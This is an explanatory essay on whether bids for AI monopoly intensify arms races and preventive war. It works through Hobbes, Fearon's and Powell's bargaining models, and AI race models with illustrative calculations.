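# How bids to establish an AI monopoly can intensify races and conflict

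## What a bid for AI monopoly is and why the transition is the problem

An AI monopoly is sole control, by one state, coalition or company, of artificial intelligence so capable that no rival can match or resist it. Nobody has one yet, but some people think somebody should. Their reasoning goes back to the English philosopher Thomas Hobbes, who argued in *Leviathan* (1651) that people who live with no power "able to overawe them all" are in a state of war, even when nobody is fighting. According to the Leviathan argument about AI, dangerous competition between governments and companies will end only when one of them can overawe all the others. A monopolist could then stop the race, take its time over safety and keep the peace. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, made a well-known version of this argument in 2024. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall,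 Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) summarizes his view as being that the United States should compete fiercely, spend part of its lead on making AI safe, and then set up an international safety regime from a position of strength.

Hobbes explains the difficulty in the same chapter, chapter 13. He starts from the idea that people are roughly equal, because even the weakest can kill the strongest, by a secret plot or by joining with others who feel the same danger. Since nobody can be sure what their neighbours are planning, Hobbes thinks the most reasonable way to be safe is "anticipation", which means mastering as many of them as possible, by force or trickery, until no remaining power is great enough to be a threat. Even people who bear no malice and would gladly have stayed within modest bounds have to expand, because they could not survive long on defence alone while others grew.

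Suppose one of these people announces that he intends to become the power that overawes the rest. The others know they can stop him now but not once he has succeeded, so they have a reason to act first. The transition problem is that trying to create a monopolist may cause the conflict that a monopolist would end. Rendall and colleagues raise this problem in response to Aschenbrenner, who they say seems to assume that the United States could reach superintelligence without China first going to war to prevent it.

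Hobbes offers less support for a unilateral bid than the name "Leviathan argument" suggests. In chapter 14 he tells people to give up their right to everything only when others will do the same, since whoever disarms alone exposes himself to attack. He adds that no one can sign away the right to resist a violent attack, in part because the victim cannot tell whether the attackers mean to kill. A rival facing a bid for AI monopoly is in much the same position. Hobbes also thought that kings, though always armed against each other in "the posture of gladiators", did not thereby make their subjects as miserable as individuals living without law. Anyone who wants a Leviathan over states therefore has to add the premise that competition over AI is much more dangerous than the armed rivalry Hobbes thought countries could live with. Advocates of a monopoly usually add this premise and give superintelligence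 as the reason.

### The terms

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that matches humans at most cognitive tasks, and superintelligence is AI that far exceeds humans at them. A decisive strategic advantage is a lead large enough for its holder to get its way against all rivals and keep that position. A bid for AI monopoly is a policy or project whose declared or apparent aim is an AI monopoly, whether or not it could succeed. The definition includes apparent aims because rivals act on what they believe, and even a project that cannot succeed can frighten them.

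*The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) argues that superintelligence would give its first owner a decisive military advantage only if two conditions hold. Military capability must advance so fast that other states cannot keep up through their own projects. The new system must also undermine nuclear deterrence, which depends on second-strike capability, the ability to retaliate with nuclear weapons after absorbing an attack. Some analysts think advanced AI might find an enemy's submarines and mobile launchers, or run a missile defence that stops every incoming missile. The political scientist James Fearon, whom Rendall and colleagues cite for the opposing view, expects countermeasures to defeat such schemes even if a superintelligence devised them.

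A preventive attack is made now to avoid facing a stronger rival later. For example, Israel bombed Iraq's unfinished Osirak reactor in 1981 because the Israeli government feared weapons that Iraq might build in future years. A preemptive attack is made because the other side seems about to strike. The usual example is Israel's attack on Egyptian airfields in June 1967, when Egyptian troops were massed in Sinai, though historians still argue about whether Egypt was going to attack. Katzke and Futerman call a strike on an unfinished AI project "preemptive", but in the stricter usage it is preventive, because the attacker fears what the project will become.

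In a security dilemma, the steps one state takes for its own safety make others less safe and lead them to respond. A government builds a missile shield to protect its cities, and its rival builds more missiles because its own deterrent now looks weaker. A commitment problem arises when a state that is growing stronger cannot bind itself not to use its future strength, so bargains made now may not hold. A government six months from superintelligence could promise to leave its rival's regime alone, but nobody could hold it to the promise afterwards. Hobbes wrote that promises bind only through fear of the consequences of breaking them, and a successful monopolist would have little to fear. This makes it hard to provide reassurance, meaning words or acts intended to convince a rival that an advantage will not be used against its survival. Technology denial, which cuts a rival off from goods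 or knowledge it needs to compete, tends to undermine reassurance.

### The causal chain

The claim that bids for AI monopoly intensify races and conflict is really a chain of smaller claims, and each of them could be false:

1. Rivals notice the bid.
2. They believe it could succeed.
3. They expect to be harmed if it does.
4. They have a response open to them: race, steal, sabotage or strike.
5. That response raises the total risk, whether of war or of losing control of the AI.

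The probabilities of the links multiply. If each link had a 0.8 probability of holding, given the ones before it, the whole chain would hold about a third of the time. The 0.8 is only an illustration, since nobody has measured it. A one-in-three chance would still be high when the last link includes nuclear war, but a reader who finds every link plausible can easily become too confident in the conclusion.

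Katzke and Futerman accept the premises of the case for racing, that superintelligence would bring decisive military advantage and that governments are rational and know this, but argue that the same premises give rivals a reason to attack. They think a state can avoid a serious risk of great-power war only if its rivals do not grasp what superintelligence means, if it can keep the project secret, or if its rivals believe they can win the race themselves. The first condition contradicts the premises, since nobody has a reason to hurry if rivals cannot see the threat. Secrecy would leave rivals unaware that there was a project to attack, but Katzke and Futerman consider it unlikely at the scale of computing required. The third condition requires a close race, which a state seeking a monopoly is unlikely to want, and rivals would still respond, by racing instead of attacking.

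The advocates' own writing gives some support to the third link. Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, wrote in 2024 that a coalition of democracies should use AI to achieve "robust military superiority", and that this might lead to an "eternal 1991", referring to the year the Soviet Union collapsed. Katzke and Futerman reasonably observe that officials in Moscow or Beijing would find such passages alarming.

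The second and fourth links look weaker. Rendall and colleagues, who on the whole think a race dangerous, give several reasons to doubt that it would lead to preventive war. Officials who have never seen a superintelligence may dismiss the idea as science fiction. Cyberattacks might not stop a determined program. Bombing data centres might, but the two leading countries both have nuclear weapons, and it is hard to imagine either attacking the other over something that looks so harmless. But they also point out that the United States risked nuclear war in the Cuban missile crisis rather than accept a change in the balance of power, and they think an attack much more likely if a rival could plainly see the leader's AI systems building better successors at increasing speed. Katzke and Futerman add that an attacker might limit itself to a cyberattack or conventional strikes on data centres and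 chip factories, and gamble that the victim would not respond with nuclear weapons. Whether it would take that gamble depends heavily on how confident it is that the conflict would not escalate. Some strategists think the threat of such sabotage discourages anyone from making a bid at all, a stable form of deterrence called Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM).

The fifth link is not automatic either. A race leaves less time for safety work, which raises the risk of an accident for everyone. The effect of theft is less clear. A government that has stolen the leader's best model has less reason to fear the leader, and so less reason to attack, but two states then have a system that neither may be able to control.

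Saying that a bid "intensifies" races and conflict also requires a baseline. One baseline is continued competition without a bid, in which companies and governments still push ahead, spy on each other and worry. Only the additional racing, theft and fighting would then count against the bid. Advocates of a monopoly tend to compare this ordinary competition with a bid that wins quickly, so they give the transition little weight. Critics tend to compare a bid with an agreed limit on AI development, and almost any race looks reckless compared with that. People can therefore agree about how rivals would react and still disagree about whether a bid is a good idea.

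The case for the agreed limit depends on whether it is achievable. Katzke and Futerman think it is, because they see the situation as a trust dilemma rather than the prisoner's dilemma that others see. In a prisoner's dilemma, each side does better by racing whatever the other does, but in a trust dilemma each side likes mutual restraint best and races only if it expects the other to. An agreement that both sides can verify might therefore hold. Rendall and colleagues are more doubtful about the long run, because they expect better algorithms to eventually let people build superintelligence on widely available hardware, which inspectors would struggle to find.

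### American proposals and projects

The clearest official proposal for a bid came in November 2024, when the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which reports to Congress, recommended that Congress fund a "Manhattan Project-like program dedicated to racing to and acquiring" AGI. The Manhattan Project was the secret American program that built the first atomic bombs. Within days, Max Tegmark, a physicist who heads the Future of Life Institute, called the idea a "suicide race" in *Max Tegmark on AGI Manhattan Project* (2024). He objected mainly that nobody knows how to control such a system, so the winner would not really possess it. Others criticize the comparison with the bomb, including Gibbons (2026), who argues in *The Manhattan Project Mindset* that nuclear analogies are misdirecting AI policy.

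President Donald Trump's administration describes AI as a contest to be won. Rendall and colleagues quote Trump's statement "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!" and the administration's stated goal of "global AI dominance". The government's website *America's Super Intelligence Initiatives* opens with "America is in a race for Super Intelligence. We intend to win it."

That last sentence is ambiguous. On September 29, 2026, Trump signed an executive order that replaces the term "Artificial Intelligence", according to the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026). *Trump signs executive order rebranding AI as 'Super Intelligence'* (Compton, 2026) reports that federal agencies are now to write "Super Intelligence" or "SI" in official communications. In official American usage, the phrase therefore covers AI in general, including AI that helps with crop research. The order also gave the president's science adviser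 60 days to draft a legal definition, according to *Trump orders US agencies to call AI 'super intelligence'* (Stanciuc, 2026). An analyst in Beijing who reads that America is racing for Super Intelligence has to work out whether America is announcing a bid for a decisive advantage or has only renamed an old policy.

The rest of the website suggests the old policy. It uses the vocabulary of market leadership, such as building the largest "ecosystem", setting global standards and exporting American chips and models to allies and partners. The administration has also repeatedly loosened its controls on selling advanced chips abroad, which Rendall and colleagues take as a sign that it has not consistently adopted a racing posture. They also do not see the degree of secrecy that surrounded the nuclear arms race.

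The nearest thing to a national project since the Commission's report is the Genesis Mission, which Trump launched in November 2025. The Department of Energy leads the mission, which aims to use AI to double scientific productivity within a decade (Zhang, 2026, *Genesis Mission Chief Takes Stock One Year In*). It costs $5 billion (Washenko, 2026, *US outlines its $5 billion Genesis Mission to boost science with AI*). Some of the official description sounds like a bid for AI monopoly. The Department of Energy's *Artificial Intelligence* (2024), a web page updated since that date, describes the mission as "marshalling the full resources of our nation to secure technological leadership".

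The grants, however, do not resemble a crash program to build AGI before China does. The Department of Energy's *Energy Department Announces New Genesis Mission Awards to Advance Super Intelligence* (2026) lists 12 new awards worth $159 million, part of a first-year total of 297 projects. One team will build a computer simulation of a fusion device, and another will enlarge a database of RNA structures. Others will work on geothermal reservoirs, enzymes and particle physics. Universities and companies lead many of these projects, and the department publishes their names. A classified program could still exist alongside them, and a suspicious rival has to allow for that.

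### The size of the American lead

The United States is ahead of China in AI by somewhat more than half a year. The research group Epoch AI combines many tests into one scale, the Epoch Capabilities Index. Every model at the top of that scale since 2023 has been American, and Chinese models have trailed by an average of seven months, with gaps ranging from four to 14 months. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation tested the Chinese model DeepSeek V4 Pro in the spring of 2026 and put it about eight months behind, according to The Decoder's *China is falling behind in the AI race*. In late November, *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* (Ahmed, 2026) put the possible gap at up to nine months.

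Other figures make the lead look nearly gone. *China narrowing AI gap with US* (China Daily, 2026), a report in the state newspaper, put the performance gap at around 3 percent in October, the lowest on record. Stanford University's annual AI Index had put it at 2.7 percent in the spring, according to The Next Web (2026). The Stanford figure compares scores on Arena, a leaderboard on which people vote for the better of two answers. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 had 1,503 points and the best Chinese model, from ByteDance, had 1,464. The percentage difference between such scores means little because the scale's zero point is arbitrary. Under the Elo formula, which is also used to rate chess players, a gap of 39 points means that voters would prefer the American model in about 56 of every 100 comparisons. A small edge in what people like to read is compatible with a lag of seven or eight months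 on difficult work, and the lag is the better guide to military advantage.

A seven-month lead is far from a monopoly. Epoch AI estimates that since January 2026 the best open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, have been only four months behind the best closed ones on average, so even a government with no leading AI company of its own can stay fairly close. The lead would become decisive only if AI improved so quickly within those seven months that followers could never catch up, as Katzke and Futerman's first condition requires. As long as Chinese leaders doubt that this will happen, or think they could get there first, they are more likely to respond with racing and theft than with a strike.

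## Bargaining theory: when a coming shift in power makes war rational

War destroys things both sides would rather keep. If two governments could foresee roughly how a war between them would end, they could agree on that outcome in advance and save the lives and the money. Explaining a war between rational governments therefore requires showing why they missed a deal that would have left both better off, not just that one of them had something to gain. *Rationalist Explanations for War* (Fearon, 1995) framed the question this way.

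In his simplest illustration, two players divide $100. Either can start a war, which costs each player $20 and gives each an even chance of taking the whole sum. War is worth $30 to each player ($50 on average, minus $20), so both prefer any split that gives each more than $30. The argument holds as long as the players are not fond of gambling, some true probability of victory exists, and the prize can be divided.

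Two states cannot both have sole control of AI, so an AI monopoly seems impossible to divide. Powell (2006), in *War as a Commitment Problem*, points out that a deal exists even when a prize cannot be divided. If war would give one state a 60 percent chance of winning the prize, the two could hold a lottery with the same odds and avoid the destruction. But the loser would have no reason to accept the result.

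Fearon finds two main reasons why rational governments might fight anyway. One is that they have private information about their strength and resolve, such as an unreleased AI model, and an incentive to misrepresent it. The other is the commitment problem, the source of preventive war, which can happen even when both sides know everything about each other.

### The condition for a preventive war

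In Fearon's model, a rising state and a declining state divide something they both want, over and over, once per period. A period could be a year. The stake is worth 1 in each period. The rising state demands a share, and the declining state either accepts or goes to war, which settles the division for good. The rising state would win a war now with probability p, and from the next period on with a higher probability p′. Both states value a benefit next period at δ times the same benefit today, where δ is between 0 and 1, so the whole stream of stakes is worth 1/(1 − δ). War costs the declining state c. The condition for war then takes four steps:

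1. If the declining state fights now, it wins everything with probability 1 − p. War is worth (1 − p)/(1 − δ) − c to it.
2. If it waits, its prospects in a war fall to (1 − p′)/(1 − δ) − c. The rising state will then demand p′ + c(1 − δ) in every later period, which is just little enough that the declining state gives in. It cannot bind itself to ask for less.
3. The most the rising state can do to buy peace is to give up the entire current stake, worth 1. Waiting is therefore worth at most 1 + δ[(1 − p′)/(1 − δ) − c].
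4. The declining state attacks if the amount in step 1 is larger than the amount in step 3. Multiplying both by 1 − δ and cancelling gives δp′ − p > c(1 − δ)².

This is the inequality in Fearon's paper, with slightly different symbols. The left side measures how far power will shift, and the right side is the declining state's cost of war, scaled down because the benefits of winning go on forever.

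Fearon stresses that the declining state fights because it "fears the peace it will have to accept" once the rival has grown stronger, even if it does not expect an attack. His example is the 1991 Gulf War. If Iraq had gone on from Kuwait to conquer Saudi Arabia, it would not have invaded the United States, but it would have had great bargaining power because the United States relied on oil.

The inequality can overstate the range of costs at which war is rational, because step 2 lets the rising state demand more than the whole stake. Suppose, purely for illustration, that p = 0.5, p′ = 0.9 and δ = 0.9, so the whole stream of stakes is worth 10. The left side is 0.81 − 0.5 = 0.31 and the right side is 0.01c, which implies that war is rational for any cost below 31, even though a state that gave up the whole stake would lose only 10. With these numbers, the rising state's demand reaches the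 whole stake when c = 1. At higher costs the rising state takes everything, so a declining state that waits gets the first period's 1 and nothing afterwards. Fighting now is worth 5 − c, so the declining state attacks if c is below 4.

A threshold of 4 is still high. It means a rational government would accept losses worth 40 percent of the stake to avoid a shift of this size.

Powell shows more generally that war is unavoidable when the rising state's prospects in a war improve, from one period to the next, by more than a war would waste. In the example, those prospects rise from 5 to 9, but 9 next period is worth only 8.1 now, so the improvement is 3.1. If the rising state's own war costs are negligible, war occurs whenever it would cost the rival less than 3.1, however the two states bargain. If the rival's cost is between 3.1 and 4, war depends on Fearon's assumption that the rising state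 makes all the demands. Powell shows that the same mechanism covers first-strike advantages, because a state that keeps negotiating when it could have attacked gives the other side the advantage.

Powell also objects to how Fearon counts costs. If a state is patient enough, a one-off cost is almost negligible compared with benefits that last forever. In his model, war destroys a fraction of the stake in every period, and the declining state makes the offers. With the same illustrative numbers, war is then worthwhile only if it destroys less than about 24 percent of the stake, an expected loss to the declining state of about 1.2. A shift in power causes war for the same reason in both models, but the cost that would prevent war differs more than threefold between them.

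### When the shift may not come

Suppose the shift is no longer certain, but happens next period with probability q and otherwise never happens. If war costs nothing, fighting now is worth 5 to the declining state. Waiting gives it the current stake of 1, plus 0.9 times the value of its position next period, which is 5 if power has not shifted and 1 if it has. The expected total is 5.5 − 3.6q, so the state attacks if q is more than 0.5/3.6, or about 14 percent. Even when war costs nothing, a small chance of a shift isn't enough to make the state attack, because attacking gives up the concessions that a frightened rival would have made.

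The threshold rises with the cost of war:

| Cost of war to the declining state (whole stake = 10) | It attacks if the chance of the shift is above |
|---|---|
| 0 | 14% |
| 1 | 17% |
| 2 | 26% |
| 3 | 44% |
| 4 or more | It never attacks |

A strike may also fail. Suppose a costless strike cancels the shift with probability s and otherwise changes nothing. It then prevents a loss of only 3.6 × q × s, so the threshold becomes 14 percent divided by s. A strike that works half the time is worth making only if the chance of the shift is above 28 percent, and one that works less than 14 percent of the time is never worth making. Any cost raises the threshold further. A cyberattack on a rival's data centres has a low cost, but s is also low if the rival can restore its systems from backups within a week.

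### What matters most for AI

Katzke and Futerman argue that the case for racing is also a case for attacking, which is close to a verbal statement of Fearon's inequality. The forum post *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war* applies Fearon's theory directly and concludes that commitment problems in particular create a significant risk of war in the lead-up to superintelligence. The size of that risk depends on a few quantities.

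The speed of the shift matters most. Suppose the rising state's chance of victory climbs from 0.5 to 0.9 in eight yearly steps of 0.05 instead of one jump. In the first year δp′ − p is 0.9 × 0.55 − 0.5, which is slightly below zero, and it stays negative in every later year. The declining state never attacks, even if war causes no losses, because the rising state can compensate it for each small step out of that year's stake, although this takes 95 percent of the stake in the first year. A period is best understood as the time governments need to reach a new bargain and carry it out. An AI that designs better successors within a few months could shift the chance of victory by 0.4 before governments could do this, while an AI that slowly made factories and armies more efficient would leave them years to adjust.

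Something similar is true when states bargain over a source of strength, such as computing power. Powell discusses a later model of Fearon's in which states bargaining over strategic territory fight only if a small concession can cause a large change in power. In Powell's version, if war would destroy a fifth of what is at stake, fighting is certain only once a single concession would raise the other side's chance of winning by about 25 percentage points. A deal over chips is therefore much safer if a few more chips make a state slightly stronger than if some threshold number of them produces a superintelligence.

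A rival's confidence that the shift is coming matters almost as much. *Demonstrating Restraint* (Patell and Guest, 2026) lists three things a rival might doubt: whether AI can give anyone a decisive strategic advantage, whether the United States is on track to get one, and whether it would use the advantage to threaten the rival's survival. If a rival thought each had a 50 percent chance of being true, assuming the earlier ones were true, the chance of all three would be 12.5 percent. That is just under the 14 percent threshold for a costless war, but the rival also has to fear that the United States would stop short of threatening its survival and still drive much harder bargains.

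Evidence that AI is about to become very powerful would push the figure up. Clark (2025), discussing research on preventive attack from the RAND Corporation, an American policy institute, in *Import AI 430*, sees a trap for people who work on AI policy. Officials ought to know what may be coming, but those who believe in powerful AI are also more likely to consider a strike. The RAND paper, *The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence* by Burdette and Demelash, sets out the conditions that would tempt states into preventive war. Burdette and Demelash think uncertainty could either make the pressure to act especially strong or discourage leaders from taking great risks over a danger whose size and date are unclear. The model includes only the second effect, since its states weigh probabilities calmly. A government that plans for the worst case would act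 as if q were much higher than its analysts estimate.

Nuclear weapons raise c, the cost of war. Suppose that nuclear war would cost the declining state 50, five times the whole stake. Even if that state were certain of the shift, it would not attack if the chance of nuclear escalation were above 8 percent, because the expected cost would exceed 4. Fearon thinks the condition for preventive war is unlikely to hold, arguing in his chapter of *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security*, a collection by Kreps, Brundage and colleagues (2025), that a nuclear state without AGI could still deter invasion. In the model's terms, p′ would hardly change on the issues a nuclear state cares about most. Karl Mueller answers in another chapter that attacks depend on what leaders believe about the technology, even if they are wrong.

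Hostility affects the inequality only through c, the cost of war. Fearon measures this cost relative to what the states could gain from war, so c is high for states that want little from each other and low for states that want each other's territory or surrender. Two states with no malice towards each other can still satisfy the inequality, and bitter enemies do not satisfy it if their relative power is stable. *Hedging for Better Bets* models a declining state that does not know whether the rising state's aims conflict with its own. The declining state can use limited containment to make the rising state's cooperation more informative, and this is enough to prevent war even under large shifts in power. In this model, preventive war is rational only when the declining state knows that the aims are incompatible. A government that announces that it is seeking sole control of the most powerful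 AI comes close to telling its rivals that its aims are incompatible with theirs.

### Bids that rivals can see and bids they cannot

In Fearon's model, power shifts by itself, as it might when one economy grows faster than another, but a bid for AI monopoly is a choice. *Known Unknowns* (Debs and Monteiro, 2014) studies shifts caused by a military investment that takes effect only after a delay. If rivals can see the investment perfectly, there is no war, because the state considering it knows that investing would bring an attack before the investment took effect, and so does not invest. *Commitment Problems and Preventive War*, from Political Violence at a Glance, concludes that the commitment problem alone never causes war in such a case.

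War becomes possible again when states can invest in secret. A state may then hope to finish its program before its rivals can respond, and the rivals, knowing this, may attack on suspicion. With the illustrative numbers, a rival whose cost of war is 2 attacks once it thinks a secret program is more than 26 percent likely. If it correctly puts the likelihood at 30 percent, there is no program to stop in seven out of ten such wars. Debs and Monteiro present the American invasion of Iraq in 2003 as an example. In a response on the blog Duck of Minerva, the political scientist David Lake writes that a low cost of war, great uncertainty about the target's program, and an attack that would be effective each make war more likely in their model.

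This result gives some support to the view that the threat of sabotage can keep the peace, since no one would begin a visible bid that rivals could stop with little loss to themselves. It also weakens the case for keeping a project secret. Secrecy makes rivals less likely to notice a real bid, but it also makes them less able to rule out one that does not exist.

AI fits neither version neatly. Satellite images can show a large data centre, but not what it is computing or whether its owners have found a better algorithm. A rival could therefore see a large investment and still have no good estimate of q. Companies would also build most of these data centres for commercial reasons, so only a very strong threat of attack would stop them.

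### How far the assumptions hold

Under its assumptions, Fearon's model shows that fully informed, rational governments can fail to find a deal, and that not every expected decline is a reason for war. It does not provide values of p′ or q for AI, and laboratory experiments are needed to find out whether people behave like the states in the model. In 1914, German leaders feared Russia's growing strength, and Russia could not credibly promise to show restraint in the Balkans later. Fearon thinks this, combined with other causes, mainly made German leaders more willing to risk war, and did not produce the war by itself.

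The model treats each state as a single actor, but Powell shows that a state made up of rival factions may fight even when the balance of power between states is steady, if war helps the ruling faction stay in office. Suppose the state has an even chance of winning, the ruling faction must give the other faction a fifth of the spoils, and victory raises the ruling faction's chance of keeping power from 50 to 90 percent. The ruling faction then prefers war to any peace the other country would offer, unless war destroys more than about 19 percent of the stake. A leader who would lose office for "losing the AI race" might take risks that make no sense for the country. Adding more countries can make war less likely, because each would prefer that another carry out the attack and suffer the retaliation.

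The assumption that war settles the matter is probably the weakest one for AI. In *The Armed Peace*, Leventoğlu and Slantchev (2007) object that the standard theory does not explain how fighting solves the commitment problem. They model war as a series of battles, with chances to negotiate throughout, and find that the attraction of peace creates its own commitment problem. An attack on data centres would leave the victim's researchers alive and probably its methods intact. The victim, now with a grievance, would rebuild with better air defences, and the attacker would face the same decision a year or two later. To settle the matter, the attacker would have to conquer the country or change its government, which is close to impossible against a nuclear power.

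The two sides also don't have to agree about p′. With costless war and the other numbers unchanged, the declining state fights only if it expects p′ to be above about 0.56. The danger comes from a government that believes the leader's forecasts. Patell and Guest add that a rival might expect the advantage to be temporary and decide to wait it out. That would make attacking the leader less attractive, but by Powell's logic it would also give the leader a reason to use its strength before it faded.

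Finally, the declining state in the basic model can only accept or fight, but real governments can also slow the shift. Fearon notes that a rising state may benefit from giving away some of its new strength if this averts an attack. He interprets the old European practice of "compensation", in which a state that took territory let the others gain some too, in this way. The declining state can also race, steal the technology or deny the leader supplies. If any of these lowered p′ from 0.9 to 0.55, the reason for war in the example would disappear, so racing and theft can be substitutes for a strike.

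Powell describes another route to war, in which a state attacks because holding its position year after year costs more than trying to remove the threat once. In 1953 President Dwight Eisenhower wrote to his secretary of state that if the cost of staying ahead of the Soviet Union continued indefinitely, it "would either drive us to war" or into "some form of dictatorial government". He thought the United States might then have to consider whether it had a duty to future generations to start the war at the best available moment. The United States kept paying for deterrence instead.

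## Race models: how rivals' effort responds to a lead

A government that sees a rival pulling ahead and decides not to attack can still try to catch up. How hard it tries depends on two opposing forces. The further behind it is, the less each extra dollar improves its chances, so it has reason to spend less. *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) notes that economists have studied this discouragement since the patent-race models of the 1980s. But if losing would put the government at the winner's mercy, it has more at stake, so it has reason to spend more. A bid for AI monopoly strengthens both forces, because it aims to widen the lead and makes coming second worse.

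### A worked contest

Suppose the leader spends x, the follower spends y, and a dollar of the leader's money is k times as effective as a dollar of the follower's. The leader wins with probability kx/(kx + y). Winning instead of losing is worth V to each side, and each keeps spending until the last dollar adds one dollar to its expected winnings. For the leader this means Vky/(kx + y)² = 1, and for the follower Vkx/(kx + y)² = 1. Both equations hold only if x = y, so each side spends Vk/(1 + k)².

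| Leader's advantage (k) | Each side spends | Follower's chance of winning | Rise in V that restores the spending of an even race |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.25V | 50% | none |
| 2 | 0.22V | 33% | 1.1 times |
| 4 | 0.16V | 20% | 1.6 times |
| 10 | 0.08V | 9% | 3 times |
| 100 | 0.01V | 1% | 26 times |

A fourfold advantage cuts spending by about a third, but a stake only 1.6 times as large cancels the cut. If winning is worth 100 and coming second is worth 36, the stake is the difference, 64, and rivals in an even race spend 16 each. With a fourfold advantage for the leader, each spends about 10. If the leader then makes it clear that second place will be worth nothing, the stake rises to 100 and spending returns to 16. The follower's chance of winning is still 20 percent, so the fear of coming second has raised spending without changing who is likely to win. If only the follower's stake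 rises, an increase of a third is enough to bring its spending back to 16, because the leader raises its own spending only from about 10 to 12.

The table also provides the best argument for a commanding lead, since no plausible increase in the stake offsets a hundredfold advantage. Even at k = 4, the follower's expected profit after its spending is only 4 percent of V. The follower would drop out if staying in the race had a fixed cost above that, such as a new generation of data centres. But nobody has measured k for AI, and a lead of seven months does not obviously correspond to any of these rows. The model also lets the follower compete only by spending, while a government that gives up on outspending the leader may turn to theft or sabotage.

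### Buying speed with safety

Racers can also go faster by taking less care. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013; journal version 2016) introduced the model that most later work starts from. Each team has a capability and chooses a safety level s between 0 and 1. The team with the highest capability minus safety builds the AI. Its project succeeds with probability s and otherwise ends in a disaster for everyone. Each team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's success at 1 − e, where e stands for enmity. At e = 1, a team is indifferent between a disaster and a rival's success.

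If the teams can see each other's capabilities, the leader's safety level, s, depends on its lead, Δ, and the enmity between the teams, e. To overtake, the follower has to cut its own safety to just below s − Δ, which is then its chance of success. If it lets the leader win, its expected payoff is s(1 − e). These are equal when s = Δ/e, so the leader can't be safer than this without tempting the follower to overtake. The chance of disaster is 1 − s, so with a lead of 0.3 it is 40 percent when enmity is 0.5 and 70 percent when enmity is 1.

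A bigger lead therefore increases safety, as Aschenbrenner and other advocates of a lead expect, but more enmity reduces it. A bid that doubled both the lead and the enmity would leave the danger unchanged.

In the model by Armstrong and colleagues, enmity raises the danger almost by assumption, because enmity is the only reason teams care who wins and cutting safety is the only way they can change who does. Their finding about information is more surprising. For two teams with maximum enmity and capabilities anywhere from 0 to 2, their formulas give no risk of disaster if neither team knows any capabilities, even its own. The risk is 33 percent if each team knows only its own capability, and 42 percent if each knows both. When capabilities are private, only weak teams cut corners, so a reckless team can win only if every team is weak. When capabilities are public, strong teams also cut corners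 if they find that they are closely matched.

The ranking depends on the values chosen for enmity and the range of capabilities. If both are halved, the risk is 56 percent with private knowledge and 42 percent with public knowledge.

More teams usually mean more danger in this model, which supports the Leviathan argument's claim that fewer competitors are safer. But Armstrong and colleagues recommend encouraging teams to merge, which would reduce the number of competitors without anyone having to lose. They also leave out war. Nobody in the model can attack the leader, so it describes only the accidents that a bid might cause.

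### When knowledge makes a race safer

In Armstrong and colleagues' model, the team with the best score always wins, however small its lead. *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023) models a race between two states in which luck also matters. A parameter m, called decisiveness, sets how reliably better performance leads to victory. At m = 6, a state wins about 65 percent of the time if its performance is 0.1 higher than its rival's, and 95 percent of the time if it is 0.5 higher.

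Races are usually more dangerous when they are more decisive, because a small cut in safety then improves a state's odds of winning by more. Whether openness helps also depends on decisiveness, which the model represents as m. In the main numerical example, with enmity at 0.9, public knowledge of capabilities is more dangerous than private knowledge when m is above about 6, and safer when it is below. Open information lets a state that is far behind see that cutting safety is pointless, but it also shows closely matched states how little they would need to do to win. The second effect dominates only when small margins decide the race.

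Whether knowing a rival's progress is dangerous therefore depends on how predictable AI research is. Emery-Xu and colleagues expect decisiveness to rise as the route to a technology becomes clear, as it did for the atomic bomb between 1939 and 1942. They also warn that unfounded hype about rapid and certain progress can add to the danger. When a government announces that superintelligence is close and that the winner will take everything, it encourages its rivals to raise their estimates of both m and e.

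Most extensions of the model make the outcome worse. If the loser also runs risky tests, both states invest less in safety, since each controls only part of the total risk. A state that is less concerned about disasters also leads a more careful opponent to cut corners on safety.

*Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022) models how far behind a reckless follower is likely to be when states choose when to deploy a technology they do not fully understand. A weak or only moderately hostile laggard does not use the risky version unless it catches up. A very hostile laggard that is fairly close behind will use it even while behind. China is some months behind in AI and has large resources of its own, so its position looks more like that of the very hostile laggard if its government sees an American victory as intolerable. *The IAEA Solution* (Stafford and Trager, 2022) explores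 how a leader could make its lead look more tolerable by sharing other discoveries in return for the laggard's promise to leave one dangerous technology alone. When technological supremacy is very valuable, whether this deal can avert a race depends on the size of the gap.

### When racing pays whatever the rival does

Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025), in the RAND report *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, model the race with four quantities. The country that gets AGI first receives a payoff of A, and the other receives B. Each country chooses baseline or accelerated development, and accelerating gives up some protection against risk. If both choose the same speed, they are equally likely to win. If only one accelerates, the other wins with probability x, which is below one half. If either accelerates, both countries' payoffs fall by c, which represents the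 harm from misuse, loss of control or war.

Accelerating against a careful rival raises a country's expected payoff by (0.5 − x)(A − B), before subtracting c. If this gain is larger than c, the game is a prisoner's dilemma. If c is larger, it is a coordination game, which Katzke and Futerman call a trust dilemma.

A bid for AI monopoly can turn the coordination game into the prisoner's dilemma. Suppose A is 100, B is 40, x is 0.3 and c is 15. The gain from accelerating is 0.2 × 60 = 12, which is less than c, so restraint is stable. If a declared bid convinces both countries that second place will be worth nothing, B falls to 0 and the gain rises to 0.2 × 100 = 20. This exceeds c, so both countries race, although the technology and its dangers are unchanged.

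The RAND model assumes that c, the harm both countries share, is the same whether one country accelerates or both do. A country whose rival is already racing therefore adds no risk by joining in, and under the model it should race even if c stands for human extinction. Abraham and colleagues list this assumption among those that could change the result. In the example, if a second racer raised c by more than 20, a country would do better to hold back even if its rival raced.

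The geopolitical part of *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) builds racing into its payoffs even more directly, by defining a country's security as its own AI capability minus some multiple of its rival's. The formula leaves out the danger of misaligned AI, so a country that pauses alone is less secure by definition. Some officials may think this way, but the formula is not evidence that they are right to do so.

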